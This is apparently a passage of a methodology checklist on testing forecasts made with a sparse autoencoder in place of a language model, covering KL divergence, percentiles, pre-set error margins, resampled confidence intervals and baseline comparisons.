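2. Define the event and the source of the prompts before testing, and draw the test prompts from the source the forecast is about.
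3. Report the error in the event's probability. Give the KL divergence next to it, in nats per token, with the original model's probabilities as the weights.
4. Include a high percentile along with the average, and give separate figures for rare kinds of prompts that matter to the forecast.
5. For a predicted change, measure the error in the change itself on pairs of prompts.
6. For longer answers, let both models write many complete answers and compare how often the event occurs.
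7. For interventions, apply the same intervention to both models, at a layer and strength chosen in advance.
8. If the forecast includes a correction, fit it on one set of prompts and test it on another.
9. Decide in advance how much error is acceptable. Deshpande allowed the new SAE a KL divergence at most 1% higher than the ordinary one's, and fixed this margin, the sample size and the method of analysis before opening the final test text.
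10. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole texts, as he also did. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so treating his 2,048 sequences of 256 tokens as half a million separate observations would make the intervals too narrow.
11. Repeat the test with dictionaries from several training runs if the claim is about a method. An interval from one dictionary does not include the variation between runs.
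12. Compare the forecast with a simple rule, such as always predicting the original's most common answer.
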